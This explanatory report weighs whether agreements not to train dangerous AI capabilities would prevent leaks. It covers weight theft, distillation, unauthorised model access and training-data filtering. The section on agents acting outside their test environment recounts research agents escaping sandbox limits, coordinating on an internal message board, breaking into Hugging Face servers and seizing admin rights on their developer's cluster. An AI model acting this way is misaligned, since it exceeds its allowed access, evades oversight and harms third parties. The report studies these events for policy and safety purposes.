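# Agreements not to train dangerous AI capabilities, and whether they prevent leaks

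## What it means to agree not to train a capability

A non-development agreement is a promise by several AI developers or states not to train a named capability, whoever would use it. For example, a company that joined an agreement covering help with biological weapons would keep that capability out of every model it makes, including models for its own researchers or for a government client. The usual arrangement today is a deployment restriction, in which the developer trains a model with the dangerous capability and then limits who may use it and for what. A capability leaks when it passes from its developer to people or systems that should not have it. Supporters of non-development agreements argue mainly that they prevent leaks, because nobody can steal, copy or release a capability that has not been built.

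Current models are not quite assembled from capabilities that a developer chooses to include or leave out, although the argument assumes they are.

### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first output is gibberish, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and changes the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. After trillions of predictions, the model predicts text well. Predicting a chemistry textbook requires something that works like knowledge of chemistry, and this knowledge builds up in the weights even though no engineer put it there and no part of the file is labeled as chemistry.

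The developer then trains the model further. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a smaller set of data or tasks, such as sample conversations that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program until it passes its tests, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer's choice of what to train is clearest here, because someone has to create the tasks.

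A developer can train a capability deliberately, for example by giving a model thousands of exercises in breaking into practice networks. The same capability may also emerge as a by-product of training on varied text and ordinary programming tasks. An agreement that bans only deliberate training would still allow this. How much developers would have to give up under a wider ban depends on whether the capability is separable, meaning that they can leave it out of training without losing much general ability.

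Developers also cannot always tell which abilities they have trained. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a research non-profit that tests AI models, points out that fine-tuning, better prompts and added software tools can raise a finished model's performance substantially. A test without them may miss an ability the model already has. OpenAI, in the policy that METR quotes, treats any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. A developer that promises its model's weights don't contain an ability can therefore only partly check whether that is true.

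The weights also matter in practice because anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep theirs on guarded servers and sell access to the model.

### Where a developer can stop a dangerous ability

A developer can intervene at four points between the training data and a harmful use.

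| Point | What the developer does | What follows if the measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Keeps the capability out of the weights | Every copy of the model has it |
| Storage | Guards the weights against theft | The thief can run and alter the whole model |
| Access | Admits only vetted users, or offers others a reduced version | Outsiders use the capability until the developer shuts them out |
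| Requests | Trains the model to refuse, and screens questions and answers | Users get forbidden answers until the developer repairs the gap |

The measures on access and requests depend on the security of the weights. Holden Karnofsky writes in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that users can "jailbreak" a model, using certain patterns of dialogue to get it to break its rules. Even if developers solved that problem, he adds, anyone who held the weights might still be able to undo the refusal training. METR likewise says that deployment measures in general work only while the developer keeps secure possession of the weights. If a model lacks a capability, someone who steals the weights has nothing to unlock, although they may try to add the capability by further training.

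xAI, the developer of the Grok models, accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This criterion measures how often the model answers, not what it knows, so a model could meet it and still have the dangerous capability. Amazon comes closer to intervening in training, because it reviews its training data at several stages to find and redact material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. But it lists this review, alongside refusals and filters, among the safeguards for a model with a dangerous capability, and does not promise that the capability will be absent.

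### The if-then form of company policies

Most company safety policies follow a pattern that Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model.

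In practice, this can mean stopping before a model fully has the capability. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the measures start when tests suggest the threshold is near, and he expects developers to pause further work at that point if they are not ready. An if-then commitment can therefore restrict training, but it still permits the capability once the safeguards exist.

An agreement that requires protections only once a dangerous ability appears has political appeal. People who expect the ability soon can sign because they expect protections soon, and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign because they expect to pay for little more than tests. A non-development agreement loses some of that appeal because a signatory may have to change its data and training tasks from the first day, before anyone knows whether the ability would have appeared.

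Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven companies have followed. METR compared the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve contain deployment measures, eleven contain measures to secure the weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. G42, an Emirati company, pauses work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. Microsoft pauses until mitigation practice catches up with the risk. Meta stops at its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the danger. These three commitments differ from an agreement not to train a capability because better safeguards would allow the work to resume. None of the nine elements that METR compares is a commitment to leave a capability out permanently.

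OpenAI has since applied such a policy. The version that METR compared required the company to halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity and paused internal work on it pending stricter controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding, stating that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for the release. If the company had belonged to an agreement not to develop that ability, the same test result would have been evidence of a breach.

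At least two of the twelve companies have since revised the policies that METR compared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from May 2025, described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and withdrew its pledge to pause alone if necessary, though Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to do so. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Even the recommendations assume that the capability exists. Under them, a developer whose models could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights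 will make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.

OpenAI is rewriting its policy too, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* of August 2026. Its recent proposals place controls on training, which is new. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds containment in isolated environments during research. A developer that satisfies these controls may still train the capability.

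### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a joint promise among developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which contains the text, records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

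*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, makes the commitment not to develop or deploy a model conditional. In the sentence that people cite, from the fourth paragraph, organisations "in the extreme" "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all ..."

The commitment depends on that last clause. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties, and assesses whether the remaining risk stays below them. It may define a threshold by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. If two companies trained the same capability, one could be within its commitment because it had better safeguards. The text also applies only to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a small specialised model for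 designing pathogens would fall outside it.

Regulators have largely kept to this form. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR discusses alongside the company policies, signatories proceed with development only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* makes a related criticism of the first wave of AI policy, which it says concentrates on testing finished products before they reach the public.

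Under a non-development agreement, no signatory may train the capability, however good its own safeguards are. The agreement can still have an end date or a condition for ending. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. That condition depends on the state of the science for everybody, so a single company cannot meet it by hiring more security staff. The drawback is that legitimate users also go without the capability, including those who would have used it for defence.

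### What exactly the parties give up

Similar-sounding proposals can prohibit different things. The narrowest kind names one capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen or replicating across servers without human help. It is the easiest to accept because it leaves the rest of AI development alone, but it depends heavily on how that capability is defined. Companies define the same danger differently in the thresholds that METR collects. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Amazon measures it against other publicly available research or tools. Under Amazon's wording, a model could drop below the threshold without any change to its weights, because public tools had improved.

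Under other proposals, signatories give up a class of research, such as experiments on a training method, regardless of what capability it might produce. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a paper on American law, examines a classification scheme for AI research and a system of official approval for models. It assesses such rules on grounds that include the risk of litigation under the First Amendment. Restricting research can take effect before a capability exists, but it also affects researchers whose purpose is harmless.

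The broadest promise is not to train AI above a general level of ability. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want states to prevent premature superintelligence. Nobody has to separate one skill from another under such a promise, which helps with abilities that improve along with all the others. But the parties need a measurable substitute, because a training team cannot measure superintelligence directly. MIRI's summary of the proposal describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. By limiting scale, the parties give up useful abilities along with dangerous ones, and a narrow model that needs little computing power may still fall below the limit.

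Someone who has to draft or judge an agreement therefore needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. By what routes does a capability get out, and which of them close if the developer never trains it?
2. Where the danger lies in specialist knowledge, as in biology and chemistry, can a developer leave that knowledge out and still have a useful model?
3. What can an agreement do about hacking, persuasion and AI research, where ability tends to rise with general skill?
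4. Which capabilities belong on the list, and what rule about data, tasks or scale would tell a training team what to do on Monday morning?
5. Does the promise bind armed forces, or may military laboratories train what others may not?
6. How could an inspector establish that a developer did not train something?
7. Why would a developer or a state sign while its rivals hesitate, and what would hold it to its word?
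8. If all of this worked, how much leaking would the agreement actually prevent?

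## How a capability gets out, and which routes closing the training stage would block

A dangerous capability can leave its developer in several ways. Thieves or employees can copy the weights, the developer can publish them, or a competitor can train its own model on answers the developer sells. Unauthorised people can get into a service reserved for a few vetted users. The model may also act on systems outside its test environment. Never training the capability blocks all of these routes. It does not block independent reproduction, in which outsiders build the same capability without taking anything from the first developer. The value of an agreement therefore depends on how often the other routes lead to a leak and how soon outsiders would have the capability anyway.

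### Theft and insider copying

Stealing a model's weights is much cheaper than producing them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only for the theft and for running the model, which costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

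RAND compiled 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights, drawing on published cases and interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. Many are ordinary hacking, while others involve bribing an employee, placing a candidate in a job or compromising a supplier. A strong defence against one route does not make up for a weak defence against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by an employee. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

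| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme against insider threats |
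| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection except for production use, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

In mid-2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) was still setting out what SL5 should require.

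Laboratories appear to be well short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and disgruntled employees but not a determined state. This is the author's own judgement, although Lisa Thiergart reaches a similar one in her talk *Security*. She adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. The essay's main concern is models that companies use only internally, including versions without refusal training and models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly in order to study them. A rule about deployment might not cover these models, though they could be the most dangerous ones a company has.

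RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Thiergart's *Security* gives an example of insider copying in which a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents, though these were not weights. No public case shows a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public.

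A deployment restriction on a weapons or hacking capability depends on defences against theft that would probably fail against a major state. If developers don't train the capability, a thief can't steal it but would still get a strong general model to build on.

### Deliberate release

Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The developer cannot recall the files once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the refusal training.

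A developer that intends to publish its model weights must therefore either leave a capability out or let everybody have it. An agreement not to train a short list of capabilities might suit open-weight developers better than the alternatives, since they could still publish models without those capabilities. A rule restricting access to dangerous models would require them to stop publishing those models.

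### Distillation through a paid service

Competitors can copy an ability without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

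Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, which spread the traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning, could look harmless, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

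Some of the requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a response step by step, which produces training material for another model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

These are one company's accusations. Anthropic has both a commercial and a political interest in the matter, since it supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China and presents the campaigns as an argument for those limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the case in a debate of several years over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

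The distillation campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, all of which Anthropic sells openly. A competitor needs outputs to train on, so an ability that Claude refuses to show is harder to copy. A competitor cannot use distillation to copy an ability that Claude lacks, but it can still improve its model's general skill, which brings it closer to building the missing ability itself. Anthropic adds that a model made by illicit distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

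### Unauthorised access to a restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release, and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

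This leak was less serious than a theft. Nobody has reported that the weights left Anthropic's control, and the company can shut out users once it knows about them. But the restriction reportedly failed on its first day, even though Anthropic had strong reasons to make it work. Every additional tester brings its own staff, contractors and systems, so this kind of restriction gets weaker as more legitimate users are added.

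If Anthropic had never trained the hacking ability, the group would have found nothing unusual to use. The companies Anthropic had invited would not have had that ability either.

### Agents that act outside their test environment

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to one of several research models that the company began training in May and June and did not intend to release. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because the tests were meant to find out what they could do.

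OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. The agents in this case could still use an internal service for installing software. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on this service asking others for a missing file, and over the following weeks agents came to use the service as a message board. On 26 May, an agent found a way through the service to the internet, and others later learned the method from the board. By 4 July, the agents' activity had overloaded the service and taken it down.

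OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. An internal team had seen some of the earlier messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with the outage did not know the extent of either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

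In ExploitGym, the test behind the break-in, an agent must find a software flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began to search outside services for solutions, and on 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, the agents used these credentials and several software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. Most of them already had the answers they needed. OpenAI says they continued because a public description of the test implied that a correct answer was not enough, although OpenAI's own version checked only the answer.

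Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. By then, agents had also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 20 July the company connected the alarm to the Hugging Face attack, and it has since quarantined the research model's weights.

Most of these details come from OpenAI itself. The independent research firms METR and Redwood Research also published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it provides little independent check on the two months before.

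No deployment restriction could have stopped the break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's internal testing, before any release. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated part of the attack, also in internal tests. Better isolation and faster monitoring might have stopped it, and OpenAI is now strengthening both. Strictly speaking, the capability did not leak, since OpenAI does not report that anyone outside obtained the weights. But its effects reached a third party, which someone drafting an agreement would presumably also want to prevent.

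A promise not to train autonomous hacking would have ruled out the research model, but only if OpenAI could have foreseen what its training would produce. The company found that during one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI concluded, CyberScoop reports, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, as a failure of security. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, an article from August 2026, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have made their models better at hacking by accident, in which case a ban on deliberate hacking exercises might not have been enough.

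Other developers have had similar incidents. Understanding AI lists three attacks on outside organisations by Claude models and one by a Meta model. In a safety test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose owner noticed and rejected it. Many of these models were running with their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Signatories to a non-development agreement would also have to run such tests to check that the ability is absent, so they would still need secure places to run them.

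### Independent reproduction

The routes so far all start from a developer that has the capability, but outsiders with enough data, computing power and know-how can also develop it independently. Autonomous hacking is a recent example. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence of rapid progress in it. The two companies reached this capability within months of each other, with no public sign that either copied the other.

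Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. OpenAI expects that open models will soon match the abilities its agents used against Hugging Face. If so, restricting access to a leading model gives defenders a few months before a comparable one is available for download. The lag may be longer for abilities that depend on scarce data or laboratory experience, and an average over many tasks can hide such exceptions.

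Falling costs make it easier for followers to catch up. Barnett collects estimates that imply the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run costs $80 million today and its price falls equally fast, the same ability would cost about $9 million after two years at the slow rate and about $22,000 at the fast one. The range is too wide for planning, but even at the slow rate, an ability that only a few companies can afford now would cost about $3 million in three years.

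Know-how spreads too, even from companies that guard their weights well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways outsiders could obtain the methods behind a model. Computer security alone cannot contain these methods, because some fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. The strongest protection would require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, which researchers may not accept.

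A non-development agreement would reduce this kind of leakage for the capability it names, because employees who never trained that capability would have no working method to pass on. The general methods would still spread.

### What it costs to contain a trained model

Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to prevent its misuse for as long as any copy might exist. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that this takes far more effort than preventing the training. He starts from a proposal by Scher and colleagues, under which states would limit training and gather AI chips into monitored data centres.

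His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, whereas the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. To prevent training, inspectors need to watch a limited number of large sites. To keep a finished model from running, they would also have to find the small clusters and check what each was computing.

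Deleting the model would not guarantee that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many machines and saves intermediate versions. The files are easy to copy, and the developer could easily keep one secretly. Even a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and considers creating such a model almost impossible to reverse.

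He is most worried about models that can automate AI research. Just running such a model could produce more efficient training methods, which would make the next dangerous model cheaper for others to build.

The technical comparison is convincing, but it is not a full account of costs. Barnett does not estimate what either course would cost, or weigh the savings against what users lose if nobody trains the model. His category of dangerous models also includes any that somebody could modify into a dangerous one, which leaves much room for dispute over what it covers. The savings also depend on nearly everyone holding back. If one rival has already trained the model and kept it, other countries have to pay for containment anyway, and their own restraint saves them much less.

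Preventing the training also gets harder with time. As methods improve, smaller and less visible clusters are enough, and Barnett concedes that controlling training through computing power would probably become infeasible if it took only one consumer graphics chip. He expects that governments would need some limits on AI research to keep preventing the training for more than a few months.

### Estimating what an agreement prevents

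A simple calculation combines the chance of a leak with the chance of reproduction. Suppose that n developers hold a capability. Each has a chance p of leaking it in any one year, and outsiders have a chance r of building it themselves in any one year. If these events are independent, the chance that the capability is out after T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(nT) × (1 − r)^T

The factor (1 − p)^(nT) is the chance that no holder leaks during the period, and (1 − r)^T is the chance that outsiders fail throughout. Their product is the chance that the capability does not get out. The table sets p at 5 percent and T at three years, and uses a high and a low value for r. These figures are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

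| Developers holding the capability | Chance it is out if r is 30% | Chance it is out if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 84% | 60% |
| One | 71% | 26% |
| None | 66% | 14% |

An agreement not to train a capability reduces the risk most when outsiders are unlikely to build it soon themselves. In that case, going from five holders to one lowers the risk from 60 to 26 percent, and complete restraint lowers it to 14 percent. When outsiders are likely to succeed soon, the same reduction in holders lowers the risk only from 84 to 71 percent, and complete restraint still leaves it at about two in three. Where followers are only a few months behind, r is close to 100 percent a year, and an agreement can bring at most a short delay.

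The bottom row matters for proposals that would let a single state laboratory keep the capability, because state arsenals leak too. When r is 5 percent, that exception nearly doubles the risk.

The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful, because developers use the same cloud services and software, and a state that has learned to break into one company can try the same method on the next. In the extreme case, where one flaw exposes all five holders at once, five holders are no riskier than one, so reducing their number would not reduce the risk of a leak unless it fell to zero.

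Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance of a leak per year and a fifth has a 20 percent chance. Leaving reproduction aside, the chance of a leak within three years is 55 percent. It falls to 49 percent if only the four careful developers give up the capability, and to 11 percent if only the fifth does. An agreement that attracts only the most responsible companies may therefore prevent few leaks.

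The formula also counts all leaks equally, so a few people using Mythos through a contractor's access would count as much as published weights. Anthropic can end that access, but nobody can undo the publication of weights.

The most important assumption is that r stays the same whatever the developers do. Followers learn from leaders by seeing what is possible, training on the leaders' outputs and hiring their staff. If the leaders never train a capability, outsiders lose most of that help. They may then need longer than the lag of a few months measured today, because that lag is behind leaders who did train. If restraint halved r from 30 to 15 percent, the risk after three years with no holders would fall from 66 to 39 percent. Restraint could also raise r, if a company outside the agreement saw a market that its rivals had abandoned and invested more in the capability than it otherwise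 would have.

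## Leaving out specialist knowledge: the evidence from biology and chemistry

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing material about it from the training data. Biology and chemistry seem well suited to this approach because making a weapon takes specialised facts that few other tasks require. But anyone who obtains the weights can try to train the knowledge back in, so an agreement that relies on leaving it out works only if those attempts fail.

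### The argument that dangerous knowledge is easy to exclude

Shay Ben-Moshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, made an early case for exclusion around 2023 in *On excluding dangerous information from training*. He proposed that developers of frontier models leave out information that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He considered this information narrow and self-contained, so a model would lose little else without it. Most legitimate users never need it, so companies have little reason to keep it. Detecting it also seemed to need little computing power, because a small language model could learn to recognise the relevant text. Exclusion could still work if the detector missed a moderate amount, since models at the time needed many examples to learn anything well.

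Ben-Moshe did not claim that exclusion would remove all risk or do much about superintelligence. Someone determined could still train a model, or obtain the weights and fine-tune them, but this takes know-how, money and time. He also recognized that a model might find the missing information on the internet or work it out. He expected these abilities to come late enough for exclusion to give safety researchers more time. AI products now routinely search the web, which undermines that part of his argument.

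One reader objected that a model trained without cybersecurity knowledge would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning and put the code online, where attackers could take over their computers. The reader suspected a similar problem in biology, where researchers need to know about laboratory safety. Ben-Moshe answered that safe programming requires knowledge of common mistakes, not attack techniques, and that AI developers can leave the common mistakes in the training data. He knew less about biology, but said he would be surprised if the techniques most relevant to deadly pathogens mattered to more than a negligible share of biological research.

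All of his detailed examples came from cybersecurity. But hacking ability can arise without targeted training, so his argument is more likely to be right in biology, where most of the later experiments took place.

### How data filtering works

To filter training data, a developer first defines the subject to exclude. It then collects examples of text on that subject and of text that is merely close to it, such as ordinary biology, and uses them to train a classifier, a small program that scores documents. The developer runs the classifier on the training data, removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold, and trains the model from scratch on what remains, usually with other text added to keep the amount of training the same. To measure the effect, researchers train a second model the same way on unfiltered data and test both models on the excluded subject and on general ability.

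A stricter filtering threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text, especially in the subjects closest to the excluded one. If the threshold is too lenient, the passages that get through may be enough for the model to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up basic French from the few French quotations in its English training documents.

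Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. If a news article contains one paragraph of medical detail, their method can hide that paragraph from the model and keep the rest. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine.

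Another experiment tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject left out of its training data. Models trained with the stricter form of token filtering, which replaces medical words with a blank marker, learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model but still answered other questions. Models trained with document filtering did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

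Companies already do some filtering, but they disclose little about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models. Several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the results.

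### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether filtering training data could protect open-weight models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms associated with biological threats. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage that used more specialised material. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5 percent. Running the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

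The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. They did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. A model can score well on such questions without knowing the facts. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46 percent correct, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

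In the main test, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, but it quickly undid the protection in the other models.

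O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can probably continue for a few thousand more at little extra cost, and the team's own runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. The harmless test material they used cost its creators more than $200,000. Dangerous material requires rarer expertise, so it should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

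If they are right, the protection from filtering depends on who has the weights. An individual without training in biology would struggle to collect and check the missing material. A state that can steal weights may well employ people who already know the subject, and filtering would only give them some extra work.

The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers tried to fix this with circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across most tests. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

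A developer that keeps its weights secure might find this weakness useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a single model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database of that knowledge for trusted users only. A thief who took only the weights would not get what was in the database.

The team also tried to teach the models false information about biological threats, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in their knowledge. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and in many cases the models did better on the test questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

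### Anthropic's smaller effect

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on questions about harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Anthropic reports the result as a one-third reduction in the model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25 percent. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, programming or prose.

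A drop of three points is modest, but the unfiltered model's score was so low that it could have fallen by only nine. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that filtering need not harm other abilities than that it removes dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

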